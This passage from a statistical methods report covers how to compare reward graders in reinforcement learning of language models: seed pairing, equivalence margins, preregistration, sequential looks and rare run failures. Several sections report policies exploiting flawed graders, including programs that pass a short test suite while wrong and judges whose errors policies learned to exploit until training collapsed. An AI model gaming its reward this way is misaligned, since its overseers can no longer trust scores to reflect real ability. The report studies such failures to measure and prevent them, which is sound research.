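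The pooled analysis is the pseudoreplication described earlier. If the sampling of answers were the only source of variation, the paired differences would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The observed standard deviation is 1.7 points, so the pooled analysis underestimates the variance roughly fivefold.

*Commutator Memory* (2026), a study of how training on one dataset affects training on another, calculated intervals both ways from 3 seeds with 10 trials each. For one pair of datasets, resampling all 30 trials gave an interval from 0.22 to 0.67, while resampling whole seeds gave one from −0.11 to 0.60. The study treats even the second interval as descriptive, because three seeds are too few for a formal 95% interval.

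Repeated tests of the same policy can also be nearly identical. *LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a language-model player of Connect Four, with three training seeds each. One won 75 of 180 games and the other 65. The ten-game difference came entirely from one seed, and those ten games all repeated the same moves. In seven further seeds, the average difference was −0.24 percentage points.

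A comparison of graders in Salas's study shows a similar reversal. The exact checker and the model itself each selected 24 training examples from the same pool. With the first seed, the policy trained on the checker's selections solved 102 of 160 problems, against 69 for the policy trained on the model's selections. This advantage did not replicate across eight new seeds (sign-flip p = 0.37), even though a gap that large over 160 problems looks decisive.

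*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), which trains agents to look for information, avoids the problem by applying the sign-flip test to eight paired differences, one per seed.

### When a few pairs are enough

Very few seeds can resolve an effect that is large compared with the variation between pairs. For example, Singh and colleagues used five paired seeds to compare the elaborate reward with ordinary GRPO at equal token counts. They estimated that the elaborate reward did worse by 14.3 points, with a 95% interval from 12.7 to 16.0. The interval implies that the paired differences had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the effect was about 11 times as large.

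A modest effect can also be clear if the differences hardly vary. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyLong*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to handle long documents. Their method repeatedly reselects the training data with the current model, while the older method selects it once. This is continued pretraining rather than reinforcement learning, but they ran it as three seed-matched pairs:

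| Seed | Older method | PolicyLong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 74.93 | 76.67 | +1.74 |
| 43 | 75.15 | 76.60 | +1.45 |
| 44 | 74.84 | 76.65 | +1.81 |

The mean difference is 1.67 and the standard deviation is 0.19, which gives a standard error of 0.11. Even with the multiplier of 4.30 for three pairs, the interval runs from 1.19 to 2.14. The invented experiment had one more pair and a mean about half a point lower, but its differences varied nine times as much.

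The estimate is this precise because each method gave almost the same score every time, not because the seeds were paired. The two methods' scores have a correlation of about −0.84 across the three pairs, and an unpaired analysis would give a slightly narrower interval, from 1.40 to 1.93. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, by contrast, pairing removed most of the variation, and the three gains for the smaller model give an interval from 1.8 to 2.6.

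Three seeds per arm can also be informative when the grader changes. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained 32-billion-parameter models to solve programming problems. One grader used only tests with small inputs, while another also used large inputs that make slow programs time out. The resulting policies solved 61.7% and 61.6% of the problems. An unpaired t interval for the difference, calculated from the reported standard deviations, runs from about −0.8 to +1.0 percentage points.

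The choice of tests did change how the policies failed. On hard problems, 17.3% of the programs from the small-input policies ran out of time or memory, compared with 8.7% from the policies trained on all the tests, a difference with an interval of roughly 6 to 11 percentage points. This difference is clear from the same six runs, but the direction of any small effect on the overall score is not.

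### How far to trust a small spread

Three differences can be close together by chance. With three pairs, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. For PolicyLong, the interval is 0.10 to 1.2 points.

The t interval allows for this uncertainty, which is why its multiplier is so large. However, the allowance is correct on average over all experiments, not for those singled out because their results look consistent. If the differences are normal, the estimated standard deviation will be less than a fifth of the true one about 4% of the time with three pairs and about 1% of the time with four. A laboratory that runs dozens of three-seed comparisons should expect a few misleadingly precise ones.

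The direction of PolicyLong's result survives a harsher assumption, but only barely. If the scores in each arm varied independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the paired differences would have a standard deviation of 1.4, and the interval would be 0.1 to 3.3. The size of the effect would then be much less certain. The first pair is also the run from the paper's main results, so choices made during development could have favoured it. The two later pairs average +1.63, which suggests that those choices did not favour it.

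*VectraYX-Nano* (2026) shows how agreement among a few seeds can mislead. It trained a 42-million-parameter Spanish model for cybersecurity with four seeds. On one benchmark, three runs scored exactly 0.800 and the other scored 0.700. The three matching runs alone would have given an estimated standard deviation of zero and an interval with no width. The run that scored 0.700 was also the only one trained on different hardware, so the seed may not explain the gap. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.043, calculated by dividing by the number of runs. Dividing by one less, as is usual for a sample, gives 0.050.

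*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studies errors in the notes an AI agent keeps for itself. Three seeds suggested almost no variation between seeds, but with 44 seeds the variance of the pooled results was 3.75 times as large as independent observations would give. Comparisons between paired runs were much less affected, because the seed shifted both arms together.

Rare failures are the hardest case, because a normal distribution does not describe them. If 5% of runs collapse, there is an 81% chance that none of the four seeds will, and the interval will then be too narrow and centred in the wrong place. A team can guard against this by comparing its estimated spread with the spread from earlier runs of a similar recipe. If the new spread is far smaller for no known reason, the team should recalculate the interval with the earlier spread.

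### Spreads reported in 2025 and 2026

Published standard deviations between seeds give a rough idea of what to expect. If σ is the standard deviation of one arm's scores, the number of runs per arm that gives 80% power to detect a difference Δ, without pairing, is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

The counts below include a small correction for estimating σ. With paired runs, a high seed correlation would lower most of them. The table also includes *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents try to improve a language model, and *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), which describes experiments on one or a few GPUs.

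| Source | Training | Runs | σ, in points | Runs per arm for 1 point | For 2 points | For 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Long-context pretraining, 3B | 3 | 0.04 to 0.16 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | RL for mathematics, 1.5B and 7B | 3 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 to 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Zheng and colleagues | RL for programming, 32B | 3 | Up to 0.5 | Up to 6 | Up to 3 | 2 |
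| Zheng and colleagues | RL for programming, 7B | 3 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 9 to 17 | 4 to 6 | 2 to 3 |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym* | Recipes from AI agents, 4B, most results | 3 | 1 to 3 | 17 to 143 | 6 to 37 | 3 to 7 |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym* | Same, most variable result | 3 | 6.9 | 749 | 188 | 31 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Fine-tuning to reason in Greek, 35B | 3 | 4.4 | 305 | 77 | 14 |
| *VectraYX-Nano* | Pretraining and fine-tuning, 42M | 4 | 5.0 | 394 | 100 | 17 |
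| Verma | RL for small models and agents | Not given | About 5 | 394 | 100 | 17 |

The standard deviations differ by a factor of more than 100, so no single number of seeds suits every experiment. The smallest come from scores averaged over many tasks, which removes much of the evaluation noise. Larger models seem steadier in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, but the Greek fine-tuning runs show that larger models are not always steadier. Nearly all these estimates come from only three or four runs, so the seed counts are also very rough.

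Kirouane and Petrocheilos made a similar calculation for their own results. For 90% power, they needed about 11 seeds per arm to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points. They did not have the resources to run that many seeds in either case.

Verma warns that σ in the formula must be the standard deviation across separate training runs of the same configuration, not the variation between checkpoints of one run or the margin of error of a test. Verma also points out that reducing σ can take less compute than adding seeds. In one case, storing the model's weights at lower precision cut σ to about a third and the number of seeds needed from 56 to about 6. The same book retracts an earlier claim, based on one seed, that the lower precision did not reduce quality.

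The most relevant spread for comparing graders is that of the paired differences between arms with different graders. In Singh and colleagues' two comparisons of a strict and a lenient grader, this spread was about 2.1 and 4.3 points. With four pairs, the smallest effect detectable with 80% power would be 4.5 points in the first case and 9.2 in the second. Detecting a gain of 1.3 points, the estimated gain from the better-calibrated reward described earlier, would take about 23 pairs at the smaller spread and 88 at the larger.

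## Showing that a difference is small

If a new grader is cheaper or faster than the old one, a team may only need it to train policies that are about as good. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that they are, because it may also include a large loss. The team has to show that any difference is smaller than a stated amount.

### Better, no worse and equivalent

That amount is the margin, δ, the largest difference in held-out score that the experimenters agree in advance to treat as unimportant. With Δ again standing for the average new-grader score minus the average old-grader score, a team can make three claims:

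- Superiority (better): Δ > 0.
- Non-inferiority (no worse): Δ > −δ. The new grader may train slightly worse policies, but by less than the margin.
- Equivalence: −δ < Δ < δ.

The data support a claim if the whole interval for Δ lies inside the range it allows. These invented 90% intervals use a margin of 1 point:

| 90% interval for Δ | Verdict |
|---|---|
| +0.4 to +2.6 | Better |
| −0.6 to +2.2 | No worse |
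| −0.7 to +0.5 | Equivalent |
| +0.2 to +0.8 | Better and equivalent |
| −1.8 to +1.4 | Unresolved |

In the fourth row, the gain is real but too small to matter. Knopov and Shvai found such a case in 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pretrained with a different seed and then fine-tuned at two learning rates. On a test of logical inference, the two rates differed by 0.40 points, with a 90% interval from 0.28 to 0.52, which is entirely above zero and below the 1-point margin for equivalence. On a test of sentiment, the interval ran from 0.67 to 1.01, so its upper end was 0.01 points too high to show equivalence.

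A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, so "better" in this table is a one-sided claim at the 5% level. Earlier sections use 95% intervals, which set a stricter standard for "better".

### Two one-sided tests

An ordinary test assumes no difference and asks whether the data contradict that. An equivalence test assumes that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and the data have to rule this out in both directions. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the standard procedure, known as two one-sided tests or TOST. For paired seeds, the two statistics are

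t₁ = (mean + δ) / standard error

t₂ = (δ − mean) / standard error

A large t₁ rules out a loss as big as the margin, and a large t₂ rules out a gain that big. With four pairs, each test passes if its statistic exceeds 2.35, the one-sided 5% point of the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Non-inferiority requires only the first test to pass. Equivalence requires both, which happens exactly when the 90% interval fits inside ±δ.

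The four differences in the running example have a mean of 1.2 and a standard error of 0.85. With a margin of 1 point, t₁ is 2.58 and passes, while t₂ is −0.23 and fails. The 90% interval runs from −0.8 to +3.2. The four seeds left the outcome claim unresolved, but if the team had fixed the 1-point margin before training, it could still have concluded that the new grader is not worse by 1 point or more.

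Equivalence takes more seeds. Adapting a formula from Knopov and Shvai to paired runs, the number of pairs needed for 80% power is roughly

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × s² / δ² ≈ 8.6 × s² / δ²

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. At s = 1.71, and with a small correction for estimating s, a margin of 1 point takes about 27 pairs and a margin of 2 points about 8. These counts assume that the graders are truly equal, and a real difference inside the margin raises them quickly. In one of Knopov and Shvai's own comparisons, the requirement rose from 12 runs per method to about 42 when they assumed a true difference of just over half the margin.

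They also compared two optimizers on ten seed-matched pairs of small image classifiers and found them equivalent within 1 point. Only 3% of the possible sets of three pairs from those ten passed the same test. An equivalence test on three or four pairs will usually fail even if the methods are equally good.

### Choosing the margin

A margin should come from the decision at stake. In medicine, *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain rated on a 100-millimetre scale, where patients start to say they feel slightly better at a difference of about 9 millimetres. For graders, the margin is the smallest gain that would justify switching. If a team would switch to a slower grader only for a gain of at least 2 points, its margin is 2 points.

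The margin can also come from a published claim. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) audits a method for language models to pass each other internal states instead of text. It used the method's claimed average gain as its margin. Equivalence within that margin shows that the true effect is smaller than claimed, though it may not be zero.

*Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication study in psychology, instead used the effect that the original experiment had a 33% chance of detecting. For a gain reported from four paired seeds with a standard deviation of 1.71 points, that effect would be about 1.9 points. If the replication rules out an effect that large, the original experiment was too small to provide good evidence for the effect.

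Margins based on measurement noise are harder to interpret. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares a learned system that rescues a stalled robot arm with a script that moves the arm back. The researchers based their margin on the variation between rounds of testing and set it at 5 points, which was 37% of the one benefit they detected. They therefore use "equivalent" to mean indistinguishable at the resolution of the benchmark. Only one of the four intervals comparing the learned system with a timed version of the script fitted inside the margin, so they reported no detected difference and did not claim equivalence.

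A margin can also be too wide to be useful. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) used three runs to declare two conditions equivalent within 5 points, but 5 points was also its threshold for a meaningful effect. The paper acknowledges that the result is compatible with an effect at that threshold.

Choosing the margin after seeing the data is worse still. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tested ten pairs of network designs at three margins. Five pairs were equivalent to within 0.02 in loss, and all ten to within 0.03. The paper reported all three margins, so readers can see how much the result depends on the choice, which they couldn't if it had reported only the most favorable one.

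Poor experiments also make arms look alike. If neither policy learns anything, the two will probably be equivalent. An inaccurate evaluation grader also shrinks the measured gaps, multiplying each by its J, so the margin for measured scores should be multiplied by J too. Including a comparison with a known difference helps show that the experiment can detect one. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* included a different type of router as such a check and clearly separated it from the others.

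### Two test suites as graders

Zhang ran a preregistered non-inferiority test of whether a short test suite (about three tests per task) trains a worse policy than a long one (about a hundred).

The policy was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, trained for 400 steps on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Five policies were trained with each suite, using the same five seeds across suites. The 292 held-out tasks were 128 other MBPP exercises and 164 from HumanEval+, another programming test.

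Zhang fixed a margin of 1.5 points before collecting any pilot data. Under the plan, the short suite would count as benign if the upper end of the 90% interval for the long suite's lead was below 1.5 points and the share of false positives among rewarded programs did not rise during training.

Both conditions held. The short suite inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the long suite's held-out lead was only 0.20 points, with a 90% percentile bootstrap interval (−0.42 to +0.74) that ended well below the margin. Percentile bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with five seeds, and the t interval is wider, from −0.61 to +1.00. The highest upper end of the six intervals Zhang calculated was 1.07. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend.

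The 1.5-point margin was large compared with the improvement from training. Both arms improved on the untrained model by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, or about 2 points across all the held-out tasks. A loss of 1.5 points would be roughly three-quarters of that gain. The t interval rules out a loss that large, but it is still consistent with the short suite having reduced the gain by about half.

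### The same experiment with four seeds

The t interval makes it possible to estimate what fewer seeds would have shown. Its half-width is 0.80 points and the multiplier for five pairs is 2.13, so the standard error is 0.38 and the standard deviation of the paired differences is 0.38 × √5 = 0.84 points. If the mean and standard deviation had stayed the same, the results would have been:

| Paired seeds | Multiplier | 90% interval | Below the 1.5-point margin? |
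|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.92 | −1.2 to +1.6 | No |
| 4 | 2.35 | −0.8 to +1.2 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.13 | −0.6 to +1.0 | Yes |

Four seeds could therefore have been enough to meet the margin, though a real four-seed experiment would have had a different mean and spread. If the true lead is 0.2 points and the true standard deviation is 0.84, about three in four such experiments would meet it. The conclusion would also depend on the t distribution, because an exact sign-flip test can't reach the 5% level with four pairs. Meeting a margin of half a point would require about 20 pairs for 80% power, even if the two suites were equally good.

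### What the short suite rewarded

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model. Among the programs that passed the short suite, Zhang recorded the share that failed the long one. This check takes little compute, and it predicted where false positives would appear during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across tasks. On tasks it flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

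The long suite also rejects some correct programs. For one task, a bug made its reference solution give 0 as the length of the longest run of capital letters in "Aaa", so the suite rejected programs that correctly answered 1. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded false positives under written rules, with a human ruling on each kind of exception, and found that 47.6% of these programs were actually wrong (95% interval 36.4 to 60.5). Under earlier versions of the rules, the share was 68.8% and then 59.9%.

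The audit replaced two checks that had failed. The plan originally required a blind review of 24 sampled false positives before training could begin. Zhang voided that review because eight of the verdicts depended on faults in the test suites. A second review, of 20 programs classed as wrong, also failed when evidence overturned six of the verdicts. Zhang could have calculated beforehand from the plan's numbers that the chance of passing the second review was only about 1%. Later versions of the plan required any such check to have at least an 80% chance of passing if the method was sound. Both failures came before any outcome data and concerned the labels, so they don't affect the held-out comparison.

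The many rewarded errors did little harm partly because right and wrong programs that pass the short suite in the same rollout group get the same advantage, so the update doesn't favor the wrong ones. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, and all the positive advantage went to wrong or disputed code. But the share of false positives didn't grow, and untrained models already made most of the same characteristic mistakes. Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors and did not teach new ones, but labels this part of the analysis exploratory.

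An average difference near zero can also hide harm on some tasks. On the 47 held-out exercises where the short suite was known to accept wrong programs, the long-suite arm led by 1.6 points (90% interval 0.4 to 2.8). Zhang made this split after seeing the data, and five tasks accounted for 60% of the gap.

### Replications and limits

Zhang repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, following a plan fixed before collecting data from either model. For both models, the upper end of the interval for the average gap was again below 1.5 points. On MBPP tasks alone, however, the Llama intervals were wider and extended past the margin.

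The main findings about false positives also replicated. The check on untrained samples predicted false positives with correlations of 0.81 and 0.70, and the audits found that 45% and 63% were actually wrong. The gap on the vulnerable held-out exercises did not replicate cleanly. For the deepseek model it was reversed, with the short-suite arm ahead by 1.4 points.

To test whether 400 steps were too few for the policies to learn to exploit the short suite, Zhang trained new policies from both of these models for 800 steps, with three seeds per arm. Rollout groups in which every passing program was a false positive did not become more common. This is good evidence against a rise with the deepseek model, but the Llama experiment had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise.

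Zhang limits the conclusions to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short tasks and runs of this length. Five seeds could not reliably detect a gap of between 0.2 and 1.5 points, so the result limits how large the harm could be but does not show that there was none. Zhang also scored the held-out programs with the long suite but without the original tests. Rescoring the programs from the two later models with both sets of tests changed the gap between arms by at most 0.1 points.

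### What to register beforehand

A preregistration is a dated plan that the team can't quietly change. For a comparison of two graders, besides the evaluation settings described earlier, it should state:

- The primary outcome: one held-out score, from one checkpoint and one evaluation grader.
- The margin, the reason for it, and whether the claim is superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence.
- The list of seeds, including any the team has already run.
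- The exclusions. A run that stops because of a hardware fault can restart with the same seed, but a policy that collapses keeps its score, because the grader may have caused the collapse.
- The analysis: how to calculate the interval, at what confidence level, and what the team will call each possible result.

Reusing pilot seeds can defeat the purpose of a plan. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used eight seeds to test whether a form of preference training changed a model's abilities by less than 5 points. The researchers had already run two of these seeds in a pilot, and because the training was exactly reproducible, rerunning them gave the same policies. The paper disclosed this and also reported results for the six new seeds alone.

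Choosing the wording in advance also helps. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) sets a 2-point margin and rules out treating a non-significant difference as equivalence. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) decided in advance to call a clear gain of under about a point "modest but measurable" and to reserve strong language for gains of at least 5 points.

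Sagtani and Garg also show how to change a plan openly. In their pilot, fine-tuning on worked examples nearly solved their benchmark, so they changed their question, in writing, to how much reinforcement learning adds after fine-tuning. They had already looked at one set of test problems, so they used it only for description and kept an untouched set for the main analysis. They also required the fine-tuned model to score at least 0.70 before training it further. The gain on the untouched set was 0.33 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.68). However, they trained with one seed and calculated the interval over tasks, so the result does not show whether the gain would recur in another run.

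### Adding seeds after a look

Suppose a team finds an unresolved result after four pairs, trains four more, tests again, and continues until the 95% interval excludes zero. Each test on its own has a 5% false positive rate. But the team stops at the first significant result and carries on after every other, so each look adds another chance of an error and never removes one. If the graders are equally good and the standard deviation is known, the chance of at least one false positive is:

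| Looks | Pairs at the last look | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5% |
| 2 | 8 | 8% |
| 3 | 12 | 11% |
| 5 | 20 | 14% |
| 10 | 40 | 19% |

A team that keeps adding seeds and retesting, with no limit, will eventually get a significant result. The estimate at that point will tend to be too large, because the team stops when chance has pushed it away from zero. Adding seeds until the interval fits inside a margin also raises the rate of false equivalence claims.

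A sequential design avoids this by planning the looks in advance and dividing the 5% among them, like the two-look plan described earlier. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) automates this for reinforcement learning. The experimenter fixes the number of runs per batch and the maximum number of batches. After each batch, a permutation test compares the arms using all the runs so far, with an equal share of the allowed error for each look. Training stops when the test finds a difference or the maximum number of batches is reached.

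In one example with a limit of 30 runs per algorithm, the test found a difference between two algorithms on a simulated running task after only five runs of each. On a hopping task, it reached the limit without finding a difference between the same two algorithms, and the reported result was that they perform equally. That result doesn't establish equivalence, because the procedure sets no margin for how small a difference must be to count as equivalent.

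Batches of four are too small for this method. With four independent runs per arm, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029. If there are two looks at the data, each has a limit of 0.025, which is below that minimum, so the test could never stop after the first look. Mathieu and colleagues recommend that the batch size times the number of batches be at least 30.

Alternatively, the team can run a fresh replication, treating its first four pairs as a pilot. It sets the number of new seeds in advance and runs the final test on the new pairs alone. The pilot scores then can't bias the test, but the test also loses the data from those four pairs.

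The pilot can still help to choose the number of seeds, but its standard deviation is often too low. When Knopov and Shvai tried this procedure on a collection of 1,000 trained networks, using pilots of five runs per method and aiming for 80% power, they got only 60 to 66%. Using an upper 80% confidence limit for the standard deviation raised the power to 78 to 80% but took about 50% more runs. The increase is larger in the running example, where the pilot has only four pairs. Using the upper limit there raises the standard deviation from 1.71 to 2.95 points, and the number of pairs needed to show equivalence within 1 point from about 27 to about 77.

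### Borrowing from earlier runs

A Bayesian analysis can use information from previous experiments. It combines the new data with a prior, a probability distribution for what the team believes before the new runs. The result, called the posterior, gives the probability that Δ is positive or inside the margin. Knopov and Shvai note that Benavoli and colleagues (2017) proposed judging equivalence this way, although the method doesn't by itself control the rate of false claims.

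The safest thing to borrow is usually the spread. Suppose ten earlier pairs, from a similar recipe, had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Pooling their variance with that of the four new pairs gives

variance = (3 × 1.71² + 9 × 1.5²) / 12 = 2.42

and a standard error of √(2.42 / 4) = 0.78. There are now 12 degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval narrows from −1.5 to +3.9 to between −0.5 and +2.9. This is an ordinary pooled interval, and a Bayesian model with a matching prior for the variance gives nearly the same one. It relies on the new grader not changing how much the runs vary, and would be too narrow if that grader sometimes makes policies collapse.

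Borrowing information about the effect itself is riskier. The next table analyzes the same four differences under three normal priors for Δ, treating the pooled standard deviation as exact:

| Prior for Δ | 95% posterior interval | Probability that Δ > 0 | Probability that Δ is within ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide: mean 0, SD 10 | −0.3 to +2.7 | 94% | 40% |
| Skeptical: mean 0, SD 0.5 | −0.5 to +1.2 | 80% | 94% |
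| Hopeful: mean 2, SD 1 | +0.3 to +2.7 | 99% | 21% |

The same data suggest a negligible effect under the skeptical prior and a real gain under the hopeful one. The skeptical prior carries as much information as about ten extra pairs, so it outweighs the four pairs the team trained. It already gave a 95% probability that the effect was within a point of zero, and the new runs lowered that to 94%, so it would be a mistake to present the 94% as evidence of equivalence from this experiment.

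A team might base an optimistic prior on earlier grader improvements, but published gains tend to be inflated. Even a laboratory's complete record of its own past changes helps only if the new change resembles them. With four seeds, a team should choose several priors before training, show the results under each, and report the four differences so that readers can apply their own priors.

A Bayesian analysis doesn't make it safe to keep adding seeds either. With a very wide prior, stopping when the probability of a gain or a loss passes 97.5% is almost the same as stopping when the 95% interval excludes zero, and it produces false positives about as often.

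## Effects that appear in only some seeds

A new grader may leave most runs unchanged and ruin or rescue a few. The average effect Δ is still well defined, but it may not match the effect in any single run. With only a handful of seeds, the result depends mainly on whether one of these few runs happens to be among them.

### A lenient grader and a strict one

The strict-grader experiment of Singh and colleagues on Qwen3-4B shows how an effect can appear in only some seeds. They trained on the hardest level of a mathematics collection, with twelve paired seeds. The strict grader accepted correct answers only if they were boxed, a requirement the lenient grader dropped. Both graders then scored every trained policy on the same 200 held-out problems.

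| Evaluation grader | Trained with the lenient grader | Trained with the strict grader | Mean paired difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 62.9% | 63.7% | +0.8 points | −1.9 to +3.6 |
| Strict | 52.0% | 63.1% | +11.1 points | −3.2 to +25.4 |

Two of the lenient-grader runs had drifted, meaning they had largely stopped boxing their answers. For those two seeds, the strict-grader policy scored 62.7 and 54.6 points higher on the strict evaluation. For the other ten, the difference ranged from −2.2 to +7.6 points and averaged about 1.6. The two drifted runs therefore account for 9.8 points of the 11.1-point average difference across all twelve seeds.

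The drifted policies could still do the mathematics. The narrow interval in the first row implies that no seed differed by more than about 15 points under the lenient evaluation. Whether the policies failed depends on how they are used. A program that reads the answer from the box would not find one, but this might not matter to a person.

The usual summaries describe the second row poorly. The mean of 11.1 points is far from the result for any seed. Two policies differed from their partners by more than 50 points, yet the interval includes zero, which could suggest that little happened. The median difference comes from the ten ordinary seeds and would hide the two large differences.

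The t interval copes badly with rare failures however severe they are. Suppose that k of n pairs differ by the same amount x and the rest do not differ at all. The mean divided by its standard error is then

t = √(k(n − 1) / (n − k))

The size of the failure cancels out of the t statistic, so one failed run gives t = 1 whether it lost 5 points or 60. With twelve pairs, at least four must fail before the 95% interval excludes zero.

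### What four of the twelve seeds would have shown

A team with a smaller budget might have run only four of these seeds. There are 495 ways to choose them:

| Drifted runs among the four seeds | Share of choices | Average difference, strict evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | +1.6 points |
| One | 48% | +15.9 |
| Both | 9% | +30.1 |

With four seeds, the team would have seen four small differences and no sign of a problem in 42% of cases. If one run had drifted, the t interval would have been roughly 90 points wide. The lenient evaluation would also have been largely inconclusive. With the same spread between pairs, its interval would have extended about 7 points on each side of the estimate.

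### Whether the grader caused the failures

Two failures in one arm and none in the other are weak evidence that the grader matters. An exact McNemar test uses only the pairs in which exactly one run failed, and its p-values are calculated in the same way as those of the sign-flip test. If there are two such pairs and both failures are in the same arm, the two-sided p-value is 0.5. At least six such pairs, all with the failure in the same arm, are needed for a p-value below 0.05.

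Detecting an effect that appears in only some seeds takes many seeds. If one run in six fails with the old grader and none fail with the new one, a team needs about 46 pairs for an 80% chance of seeing at least six failures. If half the runs fail with the old grader, about 15 pairs are enough.

The case against the lenient grader is stronger when Singh and colleagues' other experiments are included. The table counts the ordinary GRPO runs that had drifted at the final evaluation. They define a run as drifted if it scores more than 10 points higher under the lenient grader than under the strict one. The exact intervals were calculated for this report and give the range of failure rates reasonably compatible with each count.

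| Training | Grader | Drifted runs | Exact 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, hardest problems | Lenient | 2 of 12 | 2% to 48% |
| Same | Strict | 0 of 12 | 0% to 26% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, twice the usual budget | Lenient | 2 of 12 | 2% to 48% |
| Same | Strict | 0 of 24 | 0% to 14% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, twice the learning rate | Lenient | 5 of 24 | 7% to 42% |
| Same | Strict | 0 of 24 | 0% to 14% |

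Altogether, 9 of 48 lenient-grader runs drifted and none of the 60 strict-grader runs did. If the grader made no difference, the probability of a split this uneven would be about 0.0004. That figure is rough because the experiments used different recipes and shared some seeds. A simple explanation for the difference is that the strict grader never rewards an unboxed answer.

The failure rate also depends on the rest of the training setup, so a rate measured on one model may not hold for another. When Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on the hardest problems with the lenient grader, none of the 24 runs of ordinary GRPO drifted at any evaluation.

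On Qwen3-0.6B at twice the usual budget, the strict-grader policies scored 7.7 points higher than the lenient-grader policies under the strict evaluation, with an interval from 0.1 to 15.2. Two of the twelve lenient-grader runs drifted, and those two seeds, with differences of 41.2 and 20.7 points, account for two-thirds of the lead. Two of twelve lenient-grader runs also drifted on Qwen3-4B, but the interval there includes zero.

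### Failure counts in other experiments

A mean can also be far from a typical run. Gupta and Joshi report that the judge that led to collapse in 5 of 10 seeds wrongly accepted an average of 655 answers per run, but the median was 168. At least 87% of these errors must therefore have come from five of the ten runs. After researchers retrained the judge to resist the errors that policies had exploited, the mean was 42 and the median 40. The retraining also prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets.

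Training can fail more often with a more accurate grader. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared two judges with accuracies of 0.979 and 0.933 on the policy's own answers. Training on hard problems failed in all three seeds with the more accurate judge and in one of three with the other. Only two of the three pairs had different outcomes, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had also fine-tuned each seed's starting policy differently, in ways that made failure more likely, so these counts are not typical failure rates.

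The same study found clearer evidence that the difficulty of the training problems matters. Among 12 pairs of runs that differed only in that difficulty, seven had a failure only on the hard problems and none had a failure only on the easy ones (exact McNemar p = 0.016).

Some graders fail in every seed. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiments with planted grading errors on three seeds each. The reward levels varied somewhat, but each kind of error led to the same outcome every time, whether that was slower learning, a plateau or a collapse. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) reports even more consistent results, though its collapses came from the training setup and not from a change of grader. The policy learned from answers written by older copies of itself. At each of four learning rates, all three seeds collapsed in the same batch of answers, and at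 four lower rates, all three stayed stable for 500 steps.

Three failures in three runs are enough to reject a grader for most purposes, because they rule out a failure rate below about 37% with 95% confidence. If all three runs succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 63%.

A seed number alone does not determine whether a run fails. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026), a study of learned simulators for control tasks, found that five of eight runs with identical code collapsed. One seed collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another. The collapses were easy to miss because the validation loss kept improving throughout. Replacing a failed seed with a new one hides the failure rate without removing the cause.

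### What zero failures can rule out

If each run fails independently with probability q, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all four runs succeed, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 0.53, so the result is compatible with a grader that makes about half of all runs fail.

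| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of seeing no failure if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 66% |
| 8 | 31% | 43% |
| 12 | 22% | 28% |
| 29 | 10% | 5% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% |

For more than about ten runs, the bound is roughly 3/n. Successful runs with a different recipe, such as another model or a lower learning rate, don't count toward n unless there is good reason to think the two recipes fail equally often.

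Missing the failures also biases the reported score. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used 250 runs per setting to estimate how scores vary across runs. For one algorithm that learned to land a simulated spacecraft, most runs scored well but a long tail of runs did badly. An experiment with three seeds would most likely include only good runs, so its average score would be too high.

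### Reporting every run

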